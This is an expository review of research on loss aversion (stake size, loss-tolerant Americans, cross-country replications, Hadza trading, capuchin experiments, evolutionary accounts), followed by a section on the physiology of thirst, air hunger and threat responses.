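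Students in Ert and Erev's research were much more cautious when the stakes were higher. An even bet of 10 shekels was accepted by 48 per cent, but only 22 per cent accepted one of 100 shekels. Zeif and Yechiam found a similar decline within a single experiment, where the acceptance rate fell from 64 per cent for 10 dollars to 50 per cent for 20 dollars and 35 per cent for 40 dollars.

Other researchers disagree. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports significant loss aversion for both small and large stakes, with coefficients between 1.25 and 1.45. The coefficients were slightly lower for small stakes, but usually not significantly. Rakow and colleagues made their stakes 100 times larger by changing pence to pounds, and λ hardly changed. They may have missed some of the effect, though, because they could not calculate λ for people who refused every bet, most of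 whom were in one of the groups with large stakes.

A constant λ could explain part of the disagreement if people choose somewhat erratically. With linear value and equal weights of one half, the value of an even bet of x dollars is:

V = x/2 − λx/2 = −(λ − 1)x/2

If λ is 1.3, an even chance of winning or losing 6 dollars has a value of −0.90, and the same bet for 100 dollars has a value of −15. People could easily accept the first bet despite its slightly negative value and still reject the second. An acceptance rate near 50 per cent for small bets is therefore weak evidence that λ has fallen to 1.

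Random errors alone can't explain why 64 or 68.5 per cent accept, because they would not push a majority towards an option they dislike. Zeif and Yechiam mention that "get 0" may have sounded unappealing. In the version with real payments, they had also given each participant 8 dollars to cover losses, and people may be more willing to risk money they have just received. Ert and Erev reduced that problem by having students earn their money in a separate experiment. When these students could choose between an even bet of 10 shekels and one of 20, 58 per cent still took the larger one.

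Caution about large bets may not be loss aversion either. Ert and Erev offered the same students a choice between a certain gain and an even chance of double or nothing, so they could not lose money. The share who gambled fell from 43 per cent when the certain gain was 10 shekels to 26 per cent when it was 100 shekels, which is close to the 22 per cent who accepted the bet that could lose them 100. The students seem to have disliked large risks in general, whether or not they could lose money.

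The traditional economic account can't easily explain this caution. More than half of Zeif and Yechiam's participants refused an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 70. Anyone who refuses that bet would also refuse an even chance of winning 77 dollars or losing 70, which is Rabin's bet multiplied by seven. If she refused this smaller prize at every level of wealth, and only because each extra dollar was worth less to her, she would also have to refuse an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing 700. So people give moderate stakes more weight than their effect on total wealth would justify, as prospect theory implies, but a single λ for all stakes doesn't describe how they do this.

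### Trait, effect or product of the task

If λ measures a trait, people with a high λ in one session should also have a relatively high one in another, even if the bets are different. Rakow and colleagues tested 109 people twice, using different amounts each time, and could compare both coefficients for 88 of them. The correlation between sessions was 0.30. It was only 0.16 when based on people's ranks, which could easily be due to chance. Each person's earlier λ accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the second session beyond what the other measures explained, and the new range of amounts accounted for about 8 per cent. Changing the bets probably weakened the correlation, and earlier research with more similar tasks had found one of about 0.5. People do seem to differ consistently in λ, but the bets used to measure it affect the result almost as much as those differences do.

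When researchers remove the influence of lopsided ranges and ordered lists, λ for small bets moves towards 1, not 2. Someone defending a fixed λ could say that these influences interfere with it, as air interferes with a falling feather. Unlike most psychologists who appeal to interference, they could identify and measure it. But if the balanced task is the equivalent of a vacuum, the familiar figure of 2 needs interference to explain it.

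Loss aversion is more than a measurement mistake. Zeif and Yechiam could make it reappear by restoring the original list, and Rakow and colleagues could reproduce the influence of the range. Results that independent teams can produce and remove in predictable ways are effects in Cummins's sense, and they still need explaining. The least defensible claim is the popular textbook one that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, because it leaves out the range, order and stakes that the number depends on.

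Decision by sampling at least offers a testable explanation. Walasek and Stewart point out that small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments into it. A loss of 20 dollars is therefore larger than many of the losses a person remembers, while a gain of 20 dollars is larger than few of the gains. This would make people somewhat loss averse in daily life, and they might bring some of that into the laboratory, which could explain why λ was still 1.23 when gains and losses had equal ranges. If the explanation is right, a shopkeeper who takes in many small sums and pays a few large bills should be less loss averse than an employee who receives one salary and spends it a little at a time.

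## Loss aversion across people, societies and species

A group can be loss averse on average even if many of its members aren't. Suppose 60 people have a λ of 2 and another 40 have a λ of 0.7. Their mean λ is 1.48, so a meta-analysis would record a single estimate above 1, even though 40 of the 100 people give gains more weight than losses. Nearly 94 per cent of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' working paper were above 1, but this doesn't mean that 94 per cent of people are loss averse.

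Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* that an average of 33 per cent of participants were loss tolerant in eleven earlier studies that measured individuals' loss aversion. In their own representative survey of 3,000 people in the United States, about half were loss tolerant.

### Loss-tolerant Americans

People can show loss tolerance only in bets where the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Many experiments include few or no such bets. An earlier survey of a general population used 56 lotteries and reported a median λ of 2.38, but every lottery had an expected value of at least zero. The median also ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the assumptions used to calculate it.

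Chapman and colleagues used an adaptive method called DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), which chooses each question in the light of a person's earlier answers. It works like this:

1. The computer starts with a range of possible values for λ, from 0.1 to 4.5, and for the exponent of the value function, from 0.2 to 1.7. It treats all of them as equally likely.
2. It offers a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes.
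3. It raises the probability of the values that fit the person's answer and lowers the probability of the others, while allowing for the chance that she made a mistake.
4. It picks the next question to be as informative as possible about the values that remain plausible, and repeats the process for 10 or 20 questions.

Some lotteries contain only gains or only losses. These help to separate a dislike of risk from a dislike of losses, since either could lead someone to turn down a mixed bet. The starting range has an average λ of 2.3, so any bias from the method's assumptions should make people look more loss averse than they are.

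The researchers gave nearly the same questions to students at the University of Pittsburgh. These are the percentages who were loss tolerant:

| Version | General public | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions (public in 2020, students in 2021) | 57% | 32% |
| 10 questions, same people | 47% | 22% |
| 10 questions (public in 2015, students in 2019) | 55% | 16% |

The gap also appears in a single choice, without the use of a model. Offered an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12, 60 per cent of the public took the bet, compared with 28 per cent of the students. Before seeing the results, 87 experts predicted 31 per cent for students and 30 per cent for the public. Their prediction was close for students, the group economists usually study, but half the actual figure for the public. Only 10 per cent of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

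When nothing could be lost, 39 per cent of the American public preferred an even chance of winning 15 dollars to a certain 5.90, compared with 49 per cent of the students. The public was more cautious than the students about gains but less cautious about losses, which is hard to explain with a single attitude to risk.

People who scored higher on a nine-question test of reasoning tended to be more loss averse. The correlation was modest, at 0.20, and fell only to 0.17 after the researchers allowed for income, education and other characteristics. Among people under 35 with a college education, 31 per cent were loss tolerant, a share similar to that among the students. In other research, better reasoning was also associated with greater loss aversion in a large American sample, but not in a large Danish one.

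Loss-tolerant people seem to have understood the questions. The lowest-scoring third accepted 74 per cent of the mixed bets that were favourable on average and 60 per cent of the unfavourable ones, so they weren't choosing at random. The highest-scoring third accepted 65 and 35 per cent respectively, avoiding more bad bets but also turning down more good ones. Neither group came close to maximising its winnings. After people who failed any attention check were excluded, 53 per cent of the remaining sample were loss tolerant.

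Loss tolerance also lasts. Of the people the 2015 survey classed as loss tolerant, 71 per cent were loss tolerant again about six months later, and the two measurements of λ had a correlation of 0.38. Loss-tolerant people reported more recent gambling and had suffered more financial shocks, such as losing a job. Among people with at least 1,000 dollars of assets, they also kept a larger share in the stock market. These links with behaviour and financial shocks are weak, with correlations mostly around 0.1, and they don't show whether loss tolerance leads people into losses or repeated losses make people more tolerant.

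Two features of the method might still have raised the number of loss-tolerant people. Participants received points worth up to 15 dollars before they could lose any, so they might have felt they were playing with someone else's money. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people treated every outcome as a gain from zero. It predicted 59 per cent of choices in the longer version, compared with 74 per cent for a model in which people measured gains and losses from the points they had just received.

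The other feature is DOSE's adaptive procedure. Walasek and Stewart had shown that people look more loss tolerant when their bets contain larger losses than gains. DOSE offers worse bets to anyone who accepts a bad one, so it may make loss-tolerant people more tolerant and loss-averse people more averse, which could exaggerate how much people differ. The procedure can't easily explain the difference between the public and the students, because both groups went through it and fixed lists of bets gave similar gaps (54 against 35 per cent, and 42 against 23).

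The spread in λ matters more than the exact share. A third of the public had a λ below 0.57 and another third had one above 1.23. If value is linear, a person with a λ of 0.57 would risk 100 dollars on a coin toss to win only 57. In the longer version, almost 40 per cent of people accepted at least one bet in which the possible loss was more than double the possible gain. Exceptions this large and common rule out the claim that everyone is loss averse.

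### Comparisons between countries

The American results show a large difference between two groups in one rich Western country. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because many of them test parts of prospect theory that don't involve λ.

In 2019 researchers put 17 of the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They adjusted the amounts to local incomes and otherwise kept as close to the original wording as they could. When they pooled the countries, 94 per cent of the results matched the originals. Within individual countries 81 per cent did, and most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The participants had a median age of 29, two thirds had been to university, and 14 of the 19 countries were in Europe.

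This is impressive support for prospect theory, but none of the 17 choices measures loss aversion. Each offers only gains or only losses, such as a certain loss of 3,000 against an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, so λ has no effect on them. They test whether people overweight small probabilities, favour certainty, and become more willing to gamble when facing losses. The last pattern, the reflection effect, was the least reliable of the six effects tested, appearing in 73 per cent of the comparisons.

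One pair of questions does bear on a premise of loss aversion, that people judge outcomes from a reference point. The questions describe the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses, and people's choices shifted in the expected direction in all 19 countries. This suggests that people in each country used a reference point, but they could do so and still weigh gains and losses equally.

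The replication also provides some evidence on Gergen's worry that people change their behaviour once they learn about psychology. A third of the participants said they had heard of loss aversion, and this made a small difference in two of the 13 comparisons and no detectable difference in the rest. The choices didn't involve λ, so this shows only that knowing the term barely affects related decisions.

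Imai and colleagues cover even more people and countries (52,000 people in 69 countries), but they leave out loss aversion because Brown and colleagues had just analysed it. Their results still give an example of a cross-cultural regularity in choices. People generally respond too little to differences in probability, and Imai and colleagues put the chance that a new study would find this at 99.2 per cent. The strength of the tendency is much less predictable, and a long list of differences between studies explained only 21.5 per cent of its variation.

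They also found that the value of money levels off slightly more slowly for losses than for gains. Their averages correspond to exponents of about 0.71 for losses and 0.67 for gains. For someone with both exponents, λ would be about 20 per cent higher at 100 dollars than at one dollar, although averages from so many different studies may not describe any one person.

Olivier L'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider estimated loss aversion in an experiment across 30 countries. Brown and colleagues used the results as a benchmark for how widely individuals differ. Imai and colleagues think this benchmark probably understates the differences, because everyone did the same tasks and the researchers analysed all the data in the same way.

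### Described and experienced choices

People in these experiments read the odds before choosing, but in ordinary life they more often learn from experience how good an option is. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of choice among 561 people in 11 countries, including India, Iran, Morocco, Japan and Argentina.

Participants first learned about eight abstract symbols by choosing between them in fixed pairs and seeing the results. In one pair, both symbols could pay 1 point, one with a probability of 75 per cent and the other with a probability of 25 per cent. In another pair, the prize was 10 points, with the same two probabilities. The researchers then rearranged the pairs, so that people had to choose between these options:

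| Option | Average payoff | Position in its original pair |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 points | Better |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 points | Worse |

People who had learned the values from experience chose the 10-point option 33 per cent of the time. They seem to have remembered how each symbol compared with the one it had been paired with, rather than how many points it gave. When the researchers described the same two options in words and numbers, these people chose the 10-point option about 60 per cent of the time.

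The mistake in the learned task appeared in all 11 countries, and its size didn't differ reliably between them, but caution in the described task varied by country. In the researchers' model, the typical participant in Chile treated a prize of 10 points as if it were worth 2.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the typical participant in Israel.

The preprint calls this dependence on context a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition. The published version, *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, describes it more cautiously, as consistently present in the countries tested. The caution is justified because the study tested about 51 people per country, with an average age of 24, and could have failed to detect moderate differences between countries. One test for such differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

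No one in this experiment could lose points, so it doesn't measure loss aversion either. It is relevant because nearly all estimates of λ come from described bets, the kind of choice in which these countries differed. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports that people choose differently when they read a description of the outcomes than when they learn them from experience, even when the outcomes are equally likely. A λ estimated from described bets may therefore poorly predict how the same person behaves after winning and losing many times.

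### Trading among the Hadza

All these samples come from societies with money and shops. The Hadza of northern Tanzania live mainly by hunting and gathering. They own little more than they can carry, and they share food almost equally within a camp. If someone has two knives, a person without one will demand the spare.

Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested whether Hadza adults become attached to things they have just received. Researchers usually explain this endowment effect by loss aversion, reasoning that people feel the loss of a possession more than the gain of whatever replaces it. The study made use of a recent rise in tourism at camps near the village of Mangola, where 10 to 20 cars a week arrived in the high season by 2010, compared with about one in 1995. The Hadza there sold bows and arrows and bought food in the village.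 Tourists rarely visited camps elsewhere around Lake Eyasi, which were hard to reach.

Each of the 91 participants received one of two packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and could exchange it for the other. They then did the same with two lighters. Because the items were assigned at random, about half of the participants should have started with the one they liked less, whichever item was more popular. If they cared only about the items, about half should therefore have traded.

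| Camps | Participants | Traded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 45 | 53% | 43–64% |
| Near Mangola | 46 | 25% | 16–34% |

People in the isolated camps showed no endowment effect, while people near Mangola showed a strong one. Inertia, which Gal and Rucker proposed as an alternative to loss aversion, would have made people in the isolated camps tend to keep what they had, but they didn't. Either inertia or loss aversion could explain the reluctance to trade near Mangola.

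Apicella and colleagues considered several other explanations. Possessive people moving towards the village could explain the whole gap only if nearly all of them had moved, and only 3.8 per cent of the social ties among the camps they compared linked opposite sides of the lake. If the gap arose because the isolated Hadza were less familiar with the goods, trading should have changed gradually with distance from the village, but it depended only on which region a camp was in. The difference between the regions remained, although somewhat smaller, when the experimenter tossed a coin in front of the participant and didn't hand over either item until the participant had decided.

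The participants came from only eight camps, so other differences between the few camps near Mangola and the rest could have contributed to the result. The researchers also can't tell which part of contact with outsiders mattered, because people near Mangola had sold things, been paid for work, encountered new goods and seen tourists deal with one another. Experience of markets doesn't always produce an endowment effect. The economist John List found in 2003 that highly experienced traders of sports cards showed none.

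The experiment is strong evidence that the endowment effect isn't universal, but it is weaker evidence about loss aversion. Someone who swaps one packet of biscuits for a similar one may not feel that she is losing anything, because she has biscuits before and after, so she might trade even if she is loss-averse. Apicella and colleagues make the same point about a reader exchanging one Russian novel for another. In the American surveys, most people showed an endowment effect, but it was uncorrelated with their loss aversion. If the two have different causes, the isolated Hadza could lack the endowment effect and still turn down an even bet.

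### Monkeys with tokens

Some researchers have looked for loss aversion in animals without human culture. For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade small metal discs for food. In each session a monkey had 12 discs to spend, one at a time, with either of two experimenters. Each experimenter displayed some pieces of apple on a dish but sometimes added or removed a piece before handing over the food.

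Five monkeys took part in three experiments, one after another. The table shows their choices in the last five sessions of each experiment, after their behaviour had settled.

| Experiment | First experimenter | Second experimenter | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| 2 | Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| 3 | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

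In experiment 1 the monkeys went where they got more apple. In experiment 2 both experimenters gave the same amount on average, but all five monkeys preferred the one who sometimes added a piece over the one who sometimes took a piece away. This suggests that they used what they had first seen as a kind of reference point for judging what they received.

A preference for bonuses over penalties isn't yet loss aversion, because a monkey might like gains exactly as much as it disliked losses. Chen and colleagues got at the difference by comparing experiments 2 and 3. In experiment 2, two things favoured the first experimenter, a half chance of a gain from her and a half chance of a loss from the other. In experiment 3 the only thing in her favour was that the other experimenter always imposed a loss. If the preference is stronger in experiment 3, then:

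loss > ½ gain + ½ loss, so loss > gain

The preference was indeed stronger, at 79 per cent against 71. These figures give a crude estimate of λ if we assume that the strength of a preference is its distance from 50 per cent. A loss is then worth 29 points, and half a gain plus half a loss is worth 21, so a gain is worth 13 points and λ is about 2.2, similar to estimates for humans. But if the monkeys had chosen the first experimenter 75 per cent of the time in experiment 3, λ would have been about 1.5, and at 71 per cent it would have been 1. The whole case for loss aversion therefore depends on a difference of eight percentage points, which was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the monkeys (p = 0.023) but not for any one of them.

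Before experiment 3, the monkeys had also spent at least nine sessions learning to favour the experimenter who showed one piece. They mostly made the same choice in experiment 3, so the preference may have carried over from the earlier sessions. Chen and colleagues waited for choices to stabilise, which reduces this concern, but they didn't reverse the order of the experiments for any of the monkeys.

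After three experiments with monkeys and humans, Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) attributed the original results instead to differences in how long the subjects waited for their reward. Removing a piece of apple before lowering the dish delays the reward slightly, and animals generally prefer food sooner.

Delay fits experiment 3 especially well, because one experimenter always removed a piece and the other never changed anything. It explains experiment 2 less clearly, because both experimenters changed the amount half of the time, unless removing a piece took longer than adding one. But even a delay that mattered only in experiment 3 would undermine the claim of loss aversion, which requires the preference to be stronger there. The monkeys would still have a reference point, but no one would know how they weighed losses against gains.

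In *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008) tested the same five animals in another way. They found fruit and cereal treats that each monkey liked equally, gave it one, and offered the other in exchange. The monkeys would trade only for far more than an equally good treat. The researchers also compensated them for the effort and delay of trading and concluded that neither explained the effect. This strengthens the evidence for an endowment effect in capuchins, but it doesn't answer the objection to experiment 3, which used a different task.

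Other species don't show a consistent pattern. Chimpanzees in one experiment were reluctant to give up food but readily exchanged toys. In another, they kept tools only if they could immediately use them to get food. Orangutans showed no endowment effect even for food. When John Kagel and colleagues gave rats and pigeons gambles, prospect theory didn't explain how the animals departed from standard economic predictions. Two rhesus monkeys in *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* were roughly neutral about risk when they could gain and strongly attracted to it when they could lose. That fits prospect theory, but several earlier experiments had found that rhesus monkeys were also attracted to risk when they could gain.

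### Loss aversion on the five tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction in every population | Unproven, and doubtful | The typical American adult is close to neutral |
| Same size | Fails | In one country, students and the public differ greatly |
| Same mathematical form | Undecided | The usual equation can describe most people, but its constant changes with the task |
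| Every individual | Fails | About a third of people in earlier studies, and half of Americans, are loss tolerant |
| Every situation | Fails | Stakes, the range of bets and the default all affect it |

Loss aversion doesn't clearly pass even the test of direction, the weakest of the five. In the main American survey, the same 1,000 people were mostly loss averse after 10 questions and mostly loss tolerant after 20. The majority changed with the length of the questionnaire, so the population has no strong lean either way. Most of the evidence for a common direction comes from students, who seem to be unusually loss averse.

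Prospect theory can describe a loss-tolerant person as easily as a loss-averse one, by setting λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, to 0.6 instead of 2. That flexibility leaves only the claim that people value outcomes from a reference point and may weigh gains and losses differently. This weaker claim has better support across countries, and perhaps in capuchins, than loss aversion does. But researchers can test it only if they specify the reference point before people choose. Chapman and colleagues tried several reference points, including the sure amount and the average value of the lottery. A reference point of zero fitted choices best overall, but in the longer version at least one alternative fitted better for 47 per cent of people.

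### Evolutionary explanations

The usual evolutionary argument for loss aversion is based on scarcity. An animal with barely enough to eat may die if it misses a meal, but benefits much less from an extra one. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that put more effort into keeping what they have than into getting more. The argument is plausible for food, and it fits with chimpanzees being more attached to food than to toys.

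This evolutionary reasoning doesn't imply a constant λ, however. An animal that will starve on what it already has should gamble, because playing safe means certain death. The reasoning therefore predicts caution in some circumstances and risk-taking in others, and someone who applies it after seeing the results can explain either. To be testable, an evolutionary theory would have to specify a reaction norm, which states in advance how λ should change with hunger, wealth or the size of the stake.

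In the American data, people with lower incomes were slightly more loss tolerant, although the relationship wasn't reliable once the researchers allowed for education and cognitive ability. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the theory in which poor people have the most to fear from a loss. But losing a few dollars in an online survey is much less serious than missing a meal, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

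Chen and colleagues also offer evidence based on shared ancestry. Capuchins and humans last had a common ancestor more than 30 million years ago, and the monkeys had never traded before the experiments. If both species are loss averse, the tendency may be ancient and innate. But Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014) point out in *Nonhuman gamblers* that species can share a bias because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because they evolved it separately when they faced similar problems. Evidence from species between capuchins and humans on the evolutionary tree would help to decide between these explanations, but the results from apes are mixed and don't clearly support inheritance from a common ancestor. The capuchins also had some training by the time of the test, since they took between 8 and 13 sessions to settle on their preferences in experiments 2 and 3.

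The Hadza pose a further problem for the ancestral account. If an endowment effect was already present 30 million years ago, people who live by hunting and gathering should have it. Apicella and colleagues leave two explanations open. The effect may appear only in certain environments, and laboratory monkeys may show it because experimenters have trained them to trade, which would make them similar to the Hadza near Mangola. Alternatively, the tendency may be ancient, but the customs of hunter-gatherer life suppress it. People may have little reason to become attached to a particular item in a camp where others can claim any surplus.

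The second explanation, like the claim that the Northern Aché have a capacity for lullabies they no longer use, needs separate evidence that the capacity exists, which children might provide. American children show the endowment effect by the age of about five, and it doesn't seem to weaken as they grow up. Apicella and colleagues reply that American children learn about money and ownership very early. Young children in isolated Hadza camps would make a better test. If they cling to what they are given and then grow out of it as they learn to share, custom is probably suppressing an earlier tendency. If they trade as freely as their parents, the environment near Mangola probably creates the effect.

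The Hadza findings make it difficult to treat the endowment effect as a fixed part of human nature, although modern Hadza are not ancestral humans and their sharing customs have their own history. The most useful test of loss aversion itself would be simpler than trading biscuits. Researchers could offer people in both groups of camps an even chance of winning or losing the same amount of food, and include some bets with larger losses than gains to identify people who tolerate losses.

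## How survival drives work in the body and brain

The evolutionary argument for loss aversion relies on hunger, since an animal that misses a meal may die. Illness can affect some survival responses and spare others, although people often lump hunger, fear and pain together as a single "survival instinct". An illness that weakened a single instinct should weaken all its parts together, but some rare patients never feel pain and still get hungry and thirsty. A few have no fear of snakes or knives but panic when they breathe carbon dioxide.

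### The rise and fall of instinct

William James argued in 1890 that humans have more instincts than other animals. He defined an instinct as a way of acting that achieves some end without foresight or training. In 1908 William McDougall went further and treated instincts as the source of all human activity. He paired each of the main instincts with an emotion, such as flight with fear and repulsion with disgust.

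The lists of instincts grew quickly, and in 1924 the sociologist Luther Bernard counted several thousand supposed instincts in the literature. The psychologist Knight Dunlap had already questioned in 1919 whether there were any at all. He accepted that people have unlearned reactions, but complained that psychologists grouped these reactions by purpose and that the groups reflected the psychologists' own interests. A baby's sucking, for example, could belong to an instinct for feeding, for comfort or for staying close to its mother.

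Critics also objected that naming an instinct explains nothing. Edwin Holt joked in 1931 that psychologists credited a man who joined his fellows with a herd instinct, and a man who walked alone with an antisocial one. Molière's doctors made the same mistake when they said that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

A better explanation would identify what the body detects, where the signal goes, what the person then does and what makes her stop. Physiologists can now explain much of this for thirst.

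### Thirst and hunger

The main trigger for thirst is a rise in the blood's osmolality, the concentration of particles dissolved in it. Sweating raises osmolality because the body loses more water than salt. Two small regions beside a fluid-filled cavity in the brain detect the change. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) write in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* that one set of signals from these regions reaches the insular and cingulate cortex and produces thirst. Another set leads to the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water.

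Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery (2018), in *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality*, combined 12 trials with 167 people. In nearly all of them, researchers dripped a concentrated solution, usually salt, into a vein for two hours while participants marked on a line how thirsty they felt. On average, thirst began at 285.2 milliosmoles per kilogram, about the middle of the normal range of 275 to 295. Above that threshold it rose steadily:

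thirst = 0.54 × (osmolality − 285.2)

Thirst is measured in centimetres along the line, so it is about 2.6 cm at an osmolality of 290 and 5.3 cm at 295. Vasopressin release began at 284.3, almost the same osmolality as thirst.

In the trials, researchers fitted a line to each person's data separately, and the average correlation was 0.91. The straight line therefore does not come from averaging across people, as the power law of practice may. Thirst seems to have much the same form in different people, at least over the range that researchers can safely test.

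The threshold is less constant. Group averages ranged from 261 in seven young adults to 292 in ten older ones, although Hughes and colleagues attribute most of the variation between trials to differences in procedure. Hormones also shift the threshold. In one study, it fell from 285.5 before conception to 275.5 during pregnancy and returned to its starting value by ten weeks after birth. Some people can lack the response altogether, according to one of the trials.

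A drop in blood volume can also trigger thirst. Pressure sensors in the heart and blood vessels respond when the volume falls by more than about 8 to 10 per cent, so a person who is bleeding heavily can become thirsty even if her blood is no saltier than before. The osmotic system is more sensitive and responds after a loss of about 2 per cent of the body's water.

Thirst ends well before the blood returns to normal. Ryan (2018), in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, notes that drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation, yet animals still drink about the right amount. The brain must therefore be estimating the effect of water that the body hasn't yet absorbed. It makes similar estimates about food. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, explain that a few bites can make an animal thirsty before its blood has changed.

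In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) tested whether this early quenching is inborn. They recorded from the brain cells that promote thirst during sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but doesn't absorb the water. The cells' activity fell in proportion to the amount drunk and stayed low for tens of minutes. Licking or swallowing alone didn't have this effect, so water had to pass through the mouth. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, as a learned response does when the expected result no longer follows. The researchers concluded that animals learn from experience how much a mouthful of water will help them.

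Given this result, even the feeling of having had enough to drink seems to be partly learned, so thirst doesn't divide neatly into a fixed reflex and a flexible choice of drink. The feeling may still be universal, because every animal that drinks ordinary water learns the same thing.

Hunger and thirst cells in the brain drive behaviour differently. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on thirst cells in mice that had already drunk their fill. The mice licked a water spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for the controls. But when the researchers stimulated the cells for an hour and stopped before offering water, the mice drank no more than usual. Stimulating hunger cells in advance, by contrast, makes mice eat more later. This difference would be hard to explain if one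 general-purpose drive lay behind both eating and drinking.

### The urge to breathe

People can survive for days without water but only for minutes without air. The main signal to breathe is a build-up of carbon dioxide rather than a shortage of oxygen. The body produces carbon dioxide constantly, and it makes the blood more acidic. Cells in the brainstem detect the change and increase breathing, which removes the gas and weakens the signal. If breathing can't keep up, the person feels air hunger, the distressing urge to breathe that ends most attempts to hold one's breath.

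*Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* identifies the retrotrapezoid nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, as the main carbon dioxide sensor. The amygdala, a brain region best known for its role in fear, can also detect carbon dioxide, but its cells are roughly ten times less sensitive.

A few people are born with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, in which breathing barely increases as carbon dioxide rises. Many of them need a ventilator when they sleep. Steven Shea and colleagues reported in 1993 that such patients felt no air hunger when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath for as long as they could.

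Air hunger can also disappear temporarily in people who normally have it. *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures* describes 20 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Stimulating one part of the amygdala could stop a patient's breathing, and the pause continued well after the stimulation ended. Carbon dioxide rose, but the patients felt no air hunger. *Forebrain control of breathing* reports that stimulation for more than 30 seconds caused no discomfort, whereas people who held their breath voluntarily felt breathless within 20 seconds. Patients could start breathing again if they turned their attention to breathing. This may help explain why some people with epilepsy die suddenly after a seizure.

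Fear of suffocation varies more than the breathing reflex does. Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, had 64 healthy people take two breaths of each of four gas mixtures, containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35 per cent carbon dioxide. The more carbon dioxide a mixture contained, the more panic-like the feelings it caused, but older people were less sensitive. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation—Risks for Health or Opportunity for Physical Fitness Development?* says the gas reliably makes healthy volunteers anxious but rarely gives them a full panic attack. The anxiety may be less reliable than that, since *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* cites an experiment in which only half of the healthy participants reported more fear and anxiety.

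### From vigilance to flight

The body has a single gauge for carbon dioxide but not for outside danger. Predators vary in size and noise, and an animal has to act before it is harmed. The most influential account of how animals do this is the theory of predatory imminence, which divides defence into three stages according to how close the threat seems. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* matches each stage to an emotion, and *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* describes the bodily changes in the first two.

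| Stage | Situation | Typical response | Related emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-encounter | The place has been dangerous before, but no threat is present | Vigilance and checking for risks | Anxiety |
| Post-encounter | The animal has detected a threat | Freezing, a slower heartbeat and close attention to the threat | Fear |
| Circa-strike | Contact is about to happen | Flight, or fighting if flight fails | Panic |

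*Freeze for action* interprets freezing as preparation rather than helplessness. The body is ready to move while the brain holds a "brake" on it, and releasing the brake allows a fast response.

Brain scans show a similar change in humans as danger gets closer. In *When Fear Is Near*, volunteers in a scanner tried to escape a virtual predator in a maze, and the predator could cause them real pain. As it approached, activity shifted from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the periaqueductal grey, a much older region in the midbrain. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reports that in a follow-up study, people made more steering errors and rated their panic highest when harm was imminent. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, a 2026 review, notes that animals can carry out whole defensive behaviours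 without input from above the brainstem.

Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, found evidence that people's response to attack is only partly a fixed programme. In their experiment, 59 people walked freely around a virtual reality scene, picking fruit from a bush while bears, dogs, spiders and other threats appeared. A shelter stood five metres behind them. Participants began to flee after about 1.3 seconds when a threat would reach them within 1.5 seconds, and after 2.5 to 2.9 seconds when they had 5 seconds.

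The researchers then gave 30 of the participants an invisible force shield and let them learn that nothing could get through it. The first time a panther attacked them inside the shield, only 3 per cent ran for the shelter, compared with 80 per cent without the shield. In another test, participants learned that some panthers would stop if a person raised both hands. On the first trial with such a panther, nobody ran for the shelter, whereas 87 per cent did when the signal was absent.

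People inside the shield still picked fruit more slowly when the panther appeared (0.8 pieces a second instead of 1.1) and looked around much more. The decision to flee therefore depended on whether fleeing would help, while interrupting the task and searching for information depended on that only partly. No one was in real danger, and Sporrer and colleagues acknowledge that people with less than 1.5 seconds to respond might react in a simpler way.

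People also differed in how soon they fled. Sex, general fearfulness and fear of spiders together explained 27 per cent of this variation in one experiment and 40 per cent in the other.

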